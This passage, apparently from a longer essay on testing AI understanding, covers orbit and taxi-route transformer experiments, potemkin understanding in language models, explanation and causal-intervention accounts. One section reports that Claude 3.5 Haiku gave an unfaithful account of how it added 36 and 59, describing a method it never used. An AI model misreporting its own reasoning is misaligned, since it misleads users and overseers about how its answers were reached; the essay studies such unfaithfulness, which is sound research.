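A rough calculation shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures of 784 numbers each, like those in the cat example, and the numbers vary independently. A new picture can lie inside the hull only if each of its numbers falls between the smallest and largest values at that position in the training pictures. The probability of this is 999/1001, or about 99.8%, for any one number, but (999/1001)^784, or about 21%, for all 784. The chance of landing inside the hull is much lower still, because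 the hull fills only a small part of the region that meets this requirement. By this standard, nearly everything that neural networks do successfully is extrapolation.

François Chollet, another AI researcher, had already suggested a different standard in 2019. The numbers in real pictures do not vary independently. For example, each photograph of a teapot on a turntable is a long list of numbers, but only the angle changes, so the photographs lie along a curve. A photograph taken at 45 degrees lies between those taken at 40 and 50 on that curve, even if it falls outside the convex hull. Chollet would call a correct answer about it interpolation on the latent manifold, where a "manifold" is such a curve or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

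Freeborn thinks that both are probably right, since most successful predictions are extrapolation by the first definition and interpolation by the second. He also suspects that networks do poorly outside the manifold. If so, readers learn very little about what a system understands from being told only that it "extrapolates". Describing the new cases in terms of the target is more useful. For example, a tester might report that a program trained on falls of up to five seconds correctly predicted falls of up to twenty.

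### A network trained on planetary orbits

Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits, and Newton later derived those shapes from the force of gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also uses that force.

Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun every week in half of the systems and every six months in the others. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next positions. The network had 109 million weights and reached an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. (An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.) If understanding orbits means predicting positions in simulated solar systems, this network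 easily meets the definition.

The question was whether the network also had a world model, which is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and affects what the system does. In Newton's account, a planet's future follows from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the planet and the sun. The force between them is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

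where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

The test relied on fine-tuning, which means training a finished network a little further on a new task. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that someone who knows Newton's law needs only a few examples to start working out forces correctly, so a network that has learned the law should too. They first fine-tuned the network on 100 small artificial tasks whose answers depended in a simple way on the masses, positions and velocities. The network tended to give similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on planets in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples, and its predictions were poor.

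Finally, they fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched by computer for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's law, and three did not include distance. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

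Two papers from February 2026 explain the failure differently. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and argue that fine-tuning destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They left the network's weights unchanged and trained a linear probe, a simple weighted sum that reads a quantity from the network's internal activity. On 50 sets of out-of-distribution orbits, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A probe that read the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the network had evidently done much of the computation. They also found that training on the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, reduced how well the network represented speed and distance.

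Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In simulations of exploding stars, the networks predicted badly, and a probe for energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, most likely because the fine-tuning itself taught the network to estimate energy.

This is a serious objection to the original method, but it does not show that the network uses Newton's laws. The probe's estimates of the force were still wrong by about a quarter on average. A probe also shows only that information is present in the network, which might not use it to make predictions. Vafa and colleagues gave this as one reason for preferring fine-tuning.

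*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the way positions entered the network. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own random list of numbers, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, so it could not measure distance accurately enough to compute a force that depends on it. Liu and colleagues built a new network that received the coordinates directly, trained it on simpler orbits with added noise, and varied how many past positions it could use.

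A network given 100 past positions of a planet encoded the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly in its internal activity (an R² of about 0.998) and the force on the planet less well (about 0.9). A network given only two positions, which are enough to work out the planet's location and velocity, encoded the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The network with 100 positions made better predictions, so choosing between the two by accuracy alone would favor the one that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based network would do better in radically new situations, but they did not test this.

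The builder's choices can matter even more. Freeborn fitted two systems to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned the planet's position in the sky as a function of time and reproduced the observations without modeling an orbit. The other had Kepler's ellipse built in and estimated its eccentricity (how far it departs from a circle) at about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. But the second system could only fit ellipses, so Freeborn and Kepler deserve much of the credit for its result.

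After fine-tuning, the network in the original experiment failed to apply Newton's law to a new task. Before fine-tuning, it probably held a rough trace of the force, though it may not have needed it, since a planet's elliptical orbit is enough to predict its position. *From Observation to Insight* (July 2026) oversimplifies this result by still reporting that the experiment shows such networks fail to internalise Newtonian mechanics.

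### A network trained on taxi routes

The same dispute arose over an earlier experiment, and later work on that experiment went further towards settling it. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated turn-by-turn routes across its 4,580 intersections. Some sets of routes followed the shortest path or close to it, and another consisted of random turns. The transformers they trained learned to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far.

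Nearly 100% of the turns the networks predicted were legal. Guessing could not explain this result, as it could in Connect-4, because an intersection allows on average only about two of the eight possible turns. But a next-turn test cannot distinguish two intersections that allow the same turns, even if they are miles apart. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer stretches. If two routes end at the same corner, the same continuations must be legal after both, but the networks often violated this rule. The street map reconstructed from the networks' routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. The networks' performance also broke down when the researchers forced detours. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the real map.

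In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a faithful map inside the network trained on random routes. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also recovered 89% of the street connections they tested at intersections they had not used to build the probe.

They then checked whether the network used the map. They chose cases where the taxi was one turn from its destination and changed the network's internal record of the taxi's position to another intersection, also one turn away but in a different direction. If the network uses the record, its next turn should be right for the new position, not the old one. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network made that turn in more than half of the trials. In a smaller set of trials, inserting the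 record of a random intersection instead produced that turn only 8% of the time.

The routes implied an impossible city because the network sometimes mistakes one intersection for another. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in a fairly small space, and Beckmann and colleagues found that the signal for the true position sometimes becomes too weak to stand out. The signal for another intersection then takes over, and the network picks a turn that would be legal there. This happens mostly on long rides that are still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. Training rides began nine moves from the destination, while the rides used to reconstruct the map typically began 32 moves away. Many of these mistakes still produce a legal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns lie close together in the network's internal space.

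This account also explains the rule about routes that meet. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same corner. The network had the right corner in every pair, including the 94 that failed the original test. It lost track of its location later, during the long continuations that the test required.

If this diagnosis is right, strengthening the signal for the true position should fix the errors, and it did fix some of them. In the map test, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In the detour test, where the researchers forced the least likely legal turn three-quarters of the time, the share of taxis that arrived rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter still did not arrive, so many of the failures remain unexplained.

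The finding also depends on the training data. In two networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% and 17% of the intersections, and the networks hardly ever completed a route after a detour. For those networks, the original conclusion still seems about right.

### What success and failure show

When a system succeeds on new cases that a program with no information about the target would get wrong, its success supports a claim about cases of that kind. The success does not show which rule produced the answers. A network might predict where Mars will be next month using either ellipses or forces, and someone who only wants the position may not need to know which. The difference matters to an engineer planning a spacecraft's route, because the spacecraft leaves its ellipse when it fires its engine. The network's ability to predict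 the effect of such an intervention has to be tested separately.

How to interpret a failure depends on the account of understanding. On an ability-based account, the taxi network's failure to cross Manhattan with constant detours means it does not understand how to do so, whatever map it contains. On a model-based account, the same failure could come from a bad map or from trouble using a good one. Queloz and Beckmann warn that a model may contain a sound procedure but still give a poor answer because other mechanisms outweigh that procedure.

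That possibility could easily become an excuse for any failure. Anyone who claims that the system understands and that an obstacle caused the failure should have to name the obstacle, predict which cases it will affect, and show that removing it improves the answers. Beckmann and colleagues did much of this for the taxi network. Without such evidence, a tester has no good reason to attribute the failure to anything but a lack of understanding.

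## Understanding as the ability to explain

If understanding is the ability to explain, a network that understands the motion of Mars must be able to state what the planet's position depends on. A network that predicts where Mars will be next month may not be able to do this.

A system can explain the target, or it can explain how it reached its own answer. Suppose a version of LOOK-UP has a table of falls without air resistance and is connected to a program that answers questions in English. A user asks how far a stone falls in two seconds, gets the answer 19.6 metres, and asks why. The program replies that gravity adds 9.8 metres per second to the stone's speed every second, so the stone averages 9.8 metres per second over the two seconds. This reply correctly explains the fall, but it would be false as an explanation of how the program got its answer, because the program read the number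 from a table.

A physics teacher marking homework cares mostly about explanations of the physics. A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis needs an explanation of the illness and of how the model reached the diagnosis. If the model describes careful reasoning that it never used, the description gives her no reason to expect the model to be right about the next patient.

### Does understanding require an explanation?

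Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, holds that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing it. Someone might know Newton's laws and have heard from a reliable source that Kepler's laws follow from them, but not see how. Strevens thinks she doesn't understand why Kepler's laws hold, even though she knows every part of the explanation and that the parts fit together. The explanation must also be correct. Some creationists have a detailed story about how a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year, and they may grasp all of it, but they don't understand how the canyon formed.

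The philosopher Peter Lipton argued for the opposite conclusion, as Khalifa describes in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*. Lipton identified understanding with the benefits of an explanation: knowledge of causes, of what must happen, of what could happen, and of how different things fit one pattern. He then looked for ways to get these benefits without an explanation.

One of Lipton's examples is Galileo's argument about falling objects. If heavy stones fell faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Since it can't do both, weight can't affect how fast stones fall. Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, agrees with Lipton that someone who follows this argument comes to understand why a stone's acceleration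 doesn't depend on its mass. Yet she has no explanation, because the argument only shows that the alternative is impossible. Critics reply that she understands why it must be so, which may differ from understanding why it is so. *Understanding Necessarily and Understanding Actually* discusses this objection.

Khalifa accepts that Lipton's examples involve understanding but argues that a good explanation would always provide more of it. For the falling stones, the explanation would be that gravity pulls twice as hard on a stone with twice the mass, but such a stone is also twice as hard to accelerate, so the two effects cancel out. Galileo's argument doesn't show this.

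Another of Lipton's examples matters more for testing. Someone plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and comes to see why planets sometimes seem to move backwards in the sky. She can't put this into words and can only show people the orrery. Lipton concludes that she understands without having an explanation. Strevens replies that she has grasped an explanation but can't state it.

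Despite his title, Strevens does not think that everyone who understands can explain. He and Lipton agree that the woman with the orrery understands, even if she says nothing. A tester who wants to count a failure to explain against a system therefore has to make explaining part of the claim. There is a good case for doing so in science. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* points out that a person might predict how an object will behave without being able to make that knowledge explicit, and argues that scientific understanding also requires communicating it.

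### Questions that test an explanation

According to Queloz and Beckmann, the philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding why something is so as a cluster of abilities that show mastery of the relation between a fact and the reasons for it. Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding: not know-how*, reports considerable agreement that such abilities include constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions. (She denies that they amount to practical know-how.)

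A tester can turn this idea into tasks. Suppose a car won't start because its owner left the headlights on overnight. The system might have to explain this in its own words and also reason the other way, from the headlights to the flat battery. Then the tester changes the case. What if the owner left a door ajar, so that a small lamp stayed on for a week? What if the headlights were on but the car was plugged into a charger? A system that has memorised "headlights left on, so car won't start" will probably get the charger wrong. (Questions of this last kind are central to the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation and are a test of understanding interventions.)

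Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks propose a different test. As Kelp describes it, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and they find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, an astronomer who knows that gravity weakens with distance can see straight away that the outer planets move more slowly than the inner ones.

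This criterion is harder to apply to a neural network, which carries out millions of multiplications to produce any answer. A tester could take away its calculator and its room for written working, then ask only for the direction and rough size of an effect. The tester also has to decide whose standards apply, since de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, hold that a theory's intelligibility depends on the context and can change over time. Kelp thinks their criterion is too demanding, because Galileo's argument provides understanding without a theory of how mass and acceleration are related.

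Every such test needs someone to grade the explanations, and some mistakes are easy to miss. Kelp imagines a biology professor who invents a story in which the Indian elephant descends from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the ocean. She can elaborate on the story, correct small errors in it and draw conclusions from it. Even if the story happened to be true, inventing it would not have helped her understand elephants. Language models can also produce detailed and consistent stories, so a grader shouldn't give much credit for fluent answers to follow-up questions unless someone checks them against the facts.

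A grader can also be too strict, because many good explanations contain statements that are literally false. For example, the simplest model of a gas assumes that distant molecules exert no force on each other. Strevens interprets this assumption as the true claim that such forces make no difference to the behaviour being explained. Similarly, an explanation that ignores air resistance is correct for a dropped hammer but wrong for a feather. The grader has to check whether what the system left out would have changed the outcome.

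Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, offers a formal way to grade depth. Write t : φ for "t explains φ", and K for "the agent knows that". Minimal understanding of why φ is true requires one explanation:

∃t K(t : φ)

A child who has learned from an adult that faulty wiring caused a fire has this much. Everyday understanding, in the earlier version of the logic that Wei builds on, requires another explanation, of why the first one explains φ:

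∃t₁ ∃t₂ K(t₂ : (t₁ : φ))

For the fire, t₂ might be that a damaged wire overheats and ignites the material around it. Wei's newer system has any number of levels and a symbol for one agent understanding something better than another. It also has a rule for answers that combine alternatives. If one explanation of a forest fire is lightning and another is arson, "lightning or arson" also counts as an explanation, but always of a lower grade than either. A grader could apply the same rule to a model that avoids being wrong by listing every possible cause of a patient's fever.

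### Why a few questions are enough for people

To check whether a student knows what a haiku is, a teacher asks for a definition and perhaps an example or two, since she can't ask the student to classify every poem ever written. If the answers are correct, she concludes that the student knows. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this test works for people and when it would fail for a language model.

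They consider all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible haikus and possible definitions. An interpretation f assigns each string x the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it does not. One interpretation, f*, is correct. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, so the set of interpretations that people actually have, Fₕ, is small. A keystone is a smallest possible set of strings S such that, for any f in Fₕ,

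if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

In other words, a person who gets the keystone questions right must have the concept right.

Suppose that a haiku is any poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and that people make only three mistakes about this. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, some think it is 7-5-7, and others think any three-line poem will do. A teacher shows the class a 5-8-5 poem and a 5-7-5 poem and asks which are haikus. Only a student with the right idea will reject the first poem and accept the second, so the two questions together form a keystone, though neither would be enough alone.

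A language model might interpret a concept in a way that no person does. For example, it might apply the 5-7-5 rule except to poems about winter. If neither of the teacher's poems is about winter, the model passes, and the teacher wrongly concludes that it understands haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Keystones work for models if models can misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do.

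Benchmark scores still have some use under this argument. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. But it doesn't follow that the model can do the other things a person with that score could do.

### Models that could define a concept but not use it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They used defining a concept as the initial test of understanding. When a model passed, they gave it three kinds of task that required using the concept.

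In the classification task, the model had to decide whether something was an example of the concept. The items included recent competition poems, games written by economics PhD students, and forum posts by people asking whether they were overreacting, which behavioural scientists had labelled for signs of bias. In the generation task, the model had to produce an example that met certain constraints, such as a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy (a choice that is best whatever the others do). In the editing task, the model had to turn something into an example or a non-example, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

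The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. On the concepts they defined correctly, they failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misclassified about 27% of the examples, compared with 50% for random guessing. The reported classification failure rate is 0.55 because it is doubled so that random guessing scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest failure rate at generation, 23%, and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL had the highest, 62%.

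In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to complete a poem in that scheme whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether "out" and "soft" rhyme, it correctly said they do not. A person who answered both questions correctly would be very unlikely to write that line, except through carelessness.

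Defining a concept may be too easy a test. A student who can recite the quadratic formula may not be able to use it, so a teacher would also want to see a few worked problems. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter keystone, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly, and measured how often it then answered ten more questions without a mistake. Adding examples helped only modestly. But ten out of ten is a hard standard, since a model that is right 95% of the time would meet it only about 60% of the time.

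A bigger weakness is the argument's assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples of mistakes a person wouldn't make, not with human scores on the same tasks. This is convincing for rhymes, but less so for judging whether a stranger's post about a quarrel shows a particular bias, where many people who know the definition might disagree with the experts.

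Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether each model's answers were consistent. They had the model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether that text was an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time.

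In another test, each model answered an exam question and, if it was right, wrote five related questions, answered them and graded the answers. One model correctly identified second cousins, wrote a new question about them, answered "third cousins" and then marked its own answer wrong. On average, the grades went wrong about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because the test misses cases where a model approves its own mistake.

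The last two tests ranked the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the most inconsistent in the first and had the best score in the second, while o3-mini was the most consistent in the first and worse than average in the second. If both tests measured how coherently a model grasps its concepts, their results should roughly agree. They probably measure different things, such as how hard a model makes its own questions.

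All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Current models are much more capable, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current models would fail. The method still applies to them, because a newer model's correct definition of a concept doesn't show that it can use the concept unless somebody has checked that this model can usually use the concepts it defines correctly.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

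In the rhyme example, GPT-4o correctly explained the target but then failed to act on its explanation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that a model had done a task correctly and described a correct method for it, but not the method it had used.

The researchers traced which parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to its answer when it added 36 and 59, and found two parallel pathways. As Queloz and Beckmann describe them, one used stored associations between addition problems and their answers to estimate that the sum was around 92. The other used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Neither pathway could give the answer alone, but together they identify the correct answer, 95, as the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

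When asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and adding it to 3 and 5 to get 9. This correctly explains why the answer is 95, but it is not how Claude had worked it out. The most likely reason is that Claude learned to add by practising on many sums and learned to describe addition from text in which people explain the school method.

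Researchers call a model's account of its reasoning faithful if it matches the reasoning that produced the answer. The traced sum shows that a model can give an unfaithful account of even a very simple calculation, but measuring how often this happens requires a test that covers many cases.

One way to test a model's explanation is to change part of the input and see whether its answer changes. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. It did so reliably, but partly by using the names of actors who tended to appear in good or bad reviews. When the researchers replaced a name with one linked to the opposite verdict, the model's judgment often flipped. Suppose a newer model had the same habit and said that it judged a review positive because the critic liked the plot. A tester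 could swap the actor's name and leave the comments about the plot alone. If the verdict changed, the stated reason was at best incomplete. Repeating this with a thousand reviews would give an estimate of how often the model's stated reasons leave out something that mattered.

The opposite result is harder to interpret. If the tester deletes the praise for the plot and the verdict stays positive, the praise may still have produced the original verdict, with something else producing the new one. Queloz and Beckmann report that when researchers suppressed a component that GPT-2 used to fill in a name, other components took over its function. This kind of test is therefore better at detecting influences that an explanation omits than at proving that a stated reason had no effect.

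### A false front or separate abilities?

Queloz and Beckmann describe an imperfect but noteworthy correlation among people's abilities to explain a task, do it and spot mistakes in it. They add that the principles a person mentions normally guide what she does. An examiner can therefore ask a trainee electrician to explain how to isolate a circuit and then trust her, within limits, to do it. Conversely, a pupil who can't explain his method has probably copied the answer.

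GPT-4o correctly defined the rhyme scheme but could not write the poem, and Claude got the sum right but could not say how it had added. These cases show that the ability to explain a task and the ability to do it cannot be safely inferred from each other for every model. Mancoridis et al. and Queloz and Beckmann agree about this, but they disagree about what understanding, if any, GPT-4o had when it defined the rhyme scheme.

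Someone who has the concept of an ABAB rhyme can define it, use it and recognise it, and all three abilities express the same understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a model that defines the concept correctly only appears to understand it if its answers can't be reconciled with any idea of the concept that a person might have.

Queloz and Beckmann think that GPT-4o had some understanding of the rhyme scheme, since it explained the scheme correctly and recognised that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. On their view, the model may use separate mechanisms to explain a rhyme scheme and to write a poem. Each can be sound while the two lack the coordination that people take for granted in each other. Queloz and Beckmann point out that we can't tell from the bad line alone whether GPT-4o had no suitable mechanism for writing rhymes, or had one that stayed inactive, was misapplied or was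 overridden by other mechanisms.

There is some evidence that other processes in a model can override a reliable mechanism. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study of models that made mistakes when balancing opening and closing brackets. When researchers strengthened the reliable mechanisms inside the models, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%. Anyone judging by the original answers would have concluded that these models could not balance brackets. But this doesn't establish that GPT-4o had a working mechanism for writing rhymes that something else overrode. To show that, someone would have to find the mechanism and strengthen it.

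The dispute makes no difference to a publisher who wants rhyming verse, because the poem doesn't rhyme either way, but it matters to the developer who has to fix the model. If the model lacks the ability to write rhymes, it needs to learn it, which probably means more basic training. If the model has the ability but it is inactive or overridden, Queloz and Beckmann suggest that a lighter round of training at the end may be enough to bring it out.

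Queloz and Beckmann seem right that the word "illusion" is too strong for a model that can define a concept and spot mistakes in its use. Mancoridis and colleagues are right that an examiner would be misled if she treated the definition as proof of the model's other abilities with the concept. A company can claim separately that its model explains rhyme schemes correctly, that it writes poems in them, or that it finds errors in other people's poems. Before using success at one as evidence of another, the company has to show that the two go together in that model.

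### Passing an explanation on to a scientist

Explanation matters especially in science, where a system may find something that nobody yet understands. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, notes that philosophers have mostly asked how people can use AI to explain things. Work outside philosophy, including papers by Krenn and colleagues (2022) and Barman and colleagues (2024), has focused more on how much understanding the system itself can have or produce.

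One demanding test is whether the system can pass its understanding on to a human expert. Suppose a model predicts which compounds will work as catalysts, and its developer claims that it understands why they work. The model teaches a chemist for a day. An examiner then gives her compounds that did not come up in the lesson and asks her to predict, without the model's help, which will work and to explain why. Other chemists spend the day with the same data but without the model, then take the same test. If the first chemist does clearly better than they do, and laboratory results support her explanations, then the model has taught her something real about catalysts.

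The group without the model is essential because a good chemist might work out the explanation alone from a list of the model's predictions. Without that comparison, LOOK-UP could seem an excellent teacher even when all the understanding is the student's. Given enough entries from its table, a student who knows some algebra could discover that the distance grows with the square of the time.

A failed lesson is less informative, because the chemist may have been a poor student or the explanation may have needed ideas that chemists don't have yet. Some expertise is also hard to put into words. Stuart describes people who have learned to see tumours in X-rays or identify forged paintings, and who understand what they are looking at even if they can't spell out a method. Stuart argues that no current or near-future algorithm has such practical understanding, though people can use AI to increase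 their own. If the claim is that the model can explain catalysts to chemists, however, a failed lesson still counts as a failure.

Even when a model successfully teaches a chemist a theory of catalysts, the lesson supports only a claim about catalysts, not about how the model makes predictions. The model may have found the compounds in one way and explained them in another, as Claude did with its sum. The chemist can test the theory in the laboratory and rely on it if it is correct. She would need separate evidence that the model uses the theory before trusting its next prediction for that reason.

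## Understanding as knowing what an intervention would do

In this sense, a system understands a target if it can predict the effect of an intervention, which is a change that someone makes to the target from outside. For example, a chemist who wants to make a better catalyst needs to know what would happen if she replaced one atom with another, perhaps in a compound that nobody has ever made.

Woodward (1997) built a theory of explanation around this ability. On his account, a good explanation shows both that an outcome was to be expected and how it would have changed if the starting conditions had been different. He calls questions about such changes "what if things had been different" questions. According to Chen and colleagues, he thinks "grasping" how things connect means being able to answer these questions, including those where the answer is "nothing would change". For example, someone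 who understands cars knows that draining the battery will stop a car from starting and that repainting the car won't.

The program EQUATION can answer one question of this kind if it takes the strength of gravity as an input. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6 metres per second squared, a stone would fall 3.2 metres in two seconds instead of 19.6. LOOK-UP has only its table of falls on Earth, so it has no value for gravity to change.

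The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* defines causation in a way that fits this account: C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. The intervention must affect E only through C. A randomised trial is the standard example. If doctors choose who gets a drug, they may give it to the sickest patients, and the drug will look harmful. Assigning the drug by coin flip prevents the severity of the illness from influencing who gets it.

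Most rules correctly predict the effects of a change only within limits. A spring stretched twice as far pulls back twice as hard, until someone stretches it so far that it breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds for a much wider range of changes, but it too fails where the effects of general relativity become important. A claim about interventions should therefore state which changes it covers, as well as which cases.

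Some philosophers object that Woodward's definition is circular, because to intervene on something is already to cause it to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* replies that the definition can still be informative without reducing causation to something simpler. The circularity doesn't prevent testing, since a tester can toss a coin to decide when to intervene without having a theory of causation. Interventions that nobody can carry out are a bigger problem. No one can move a continental plate to see whether an earthquake follows, so a tester would have to use a simulation. Because small models can leave out processes that matter at full size, a system that answers correctly about the simulation may still be wrong about the plate.

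### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* labels seeing, doing and imagining. A question about seeing is "What can a doctor infer about a disease from a symptom?" A question about doing is "Will my headache go away if I take an aspirin?" A question about imagining is "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" This last kind is called counterfactual because it concerns what would have happened if something had been different.

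The example of a barometer shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the air pressure is low on 30% of days, and the needle falls exactly when the pressure is low. A storm follows with probability 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it isn't. The needle has no effect on the weather.

If someone sees that the needle is low, she can infer that the pressure is low, so

P(storm | needle low) = 0.8

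Now suppose she pushes the needle down with her finger. Pearl writes this as do(needle low). The position of the needle no longer carries any information about the pressure, which is still low with probability 0.3, so

P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

That is simply the chance of a storm on any day, and it would be the same if she pushed the needle up.

A system that had recorded the barometer needle and the weather every day for a century would be an excellent forecaster. It could still conclude that holding the needle up prevents storms, because storms followed only 10% of the time when the needle was up. More records would not correct it, because they would look identical in a world where the needle caused the storms with the same probabilities. In that world, forcing the needle down would raise the chance of a storm to 80%. Adding the pressure to the records wouldn't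 help either, since the needle and the pressure always move together. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives the general theory, including a theorem that associations are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

The answer is different again on the third rung. Yesterday the needle was low and a storm came. The storm would certainly have come even if someone had held the needle up all day, because the needle has no effect on it and everything else would have been the same.

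Even a perfect experiment may not settle a counterfactual question when nobody knows how the target works. Suppose that in a large trial, half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm everyone who would otherwise have recovered. The trial would have the same result in both cases. But a patient who took the drug and got better would have recovered anyway in the first case and not in the second, and nobody can rerun the trial on the same people without the drug. A tester therefore usually needs a target whose workings she already knows, such as a simulation, to mark a system's answers to counterfactual questions.

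The difference between seeing and doing matters for the model that predicts what people with panic disorder will avoid. If patients who carry sedatives avoid trains more than other patients do, the model can use this to make good predictions. But a therapist can't rely on those predictions to judge whether taking the sedatives away would get a patient onto a train, because severe panic may lead patients both to carry sedatives and to avoid trains.

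### Whether a capable agent must have a causal model

A system that copes well with many different interventions seems to need some knowledge of causes. Two theorems make this idea precise.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision in surroundings it can't influence, such as a sailor deciding each evening whether to sail the next day. Someone then changes the surroundings and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent has to decide well without practice in the new conditions. Each change sets or alters a variable without regard to the values of the others, or is a random mixture of such changes. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent decides well after all of these changes, then in almost every such task its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything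 that affects its success. The model is exact if the decisions are the best possible. If they are slightly worse, its errors are correspondingly small, though it may omit some weak causal links.

The proof works by finding the points where the agent's decision changes. Suppose a sailor gains as much from a calm trip as he loses in a storm, so he should sail whenever the chance of a storm is below 50%. He decides without looking at the barometer. An experimenter who can control the weather announces that she will make the day calm with probability r and otherwise force the pressure low. The chance of a storm is then (1 − r) × 0.8. A sailor who decides correctly will stay at home if r is below 0.375 and sail if it is above. The experimenter can use that switching point to calculate the chance of a storm under low pressure, 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.375) = 0.8, without asking him about pressure.

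She can find out about the needle in the same way. She announces that she will raise a storm with probability r and otherwise force the needle down. The sailor stops sailing when r passes about 0.275, whether she forces the needle down or up, which shows that he treats the needle as making no difference.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has had a certain treatment. To sort the new patients well from the start, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. Their theorem does not cover a doctor who treats the patients herself, because her decisions would change the patients' condition. They expected the proof could be extended to such tasks, and a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) addresses that case.

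Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do change their surroundings and who pursue goals with several steps. They assume that the surroundings have a finite number of states, that the agent sees everything relevant, that the probabilities stay fixed, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent also has to be competent. For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Someone who can observe its choices can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

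√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a lever that opens a door half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimated probability that the lever opens the door is off by at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of up to 51 steps. This limit falls to about 0.01 if the agent can handle 5,001 steps.

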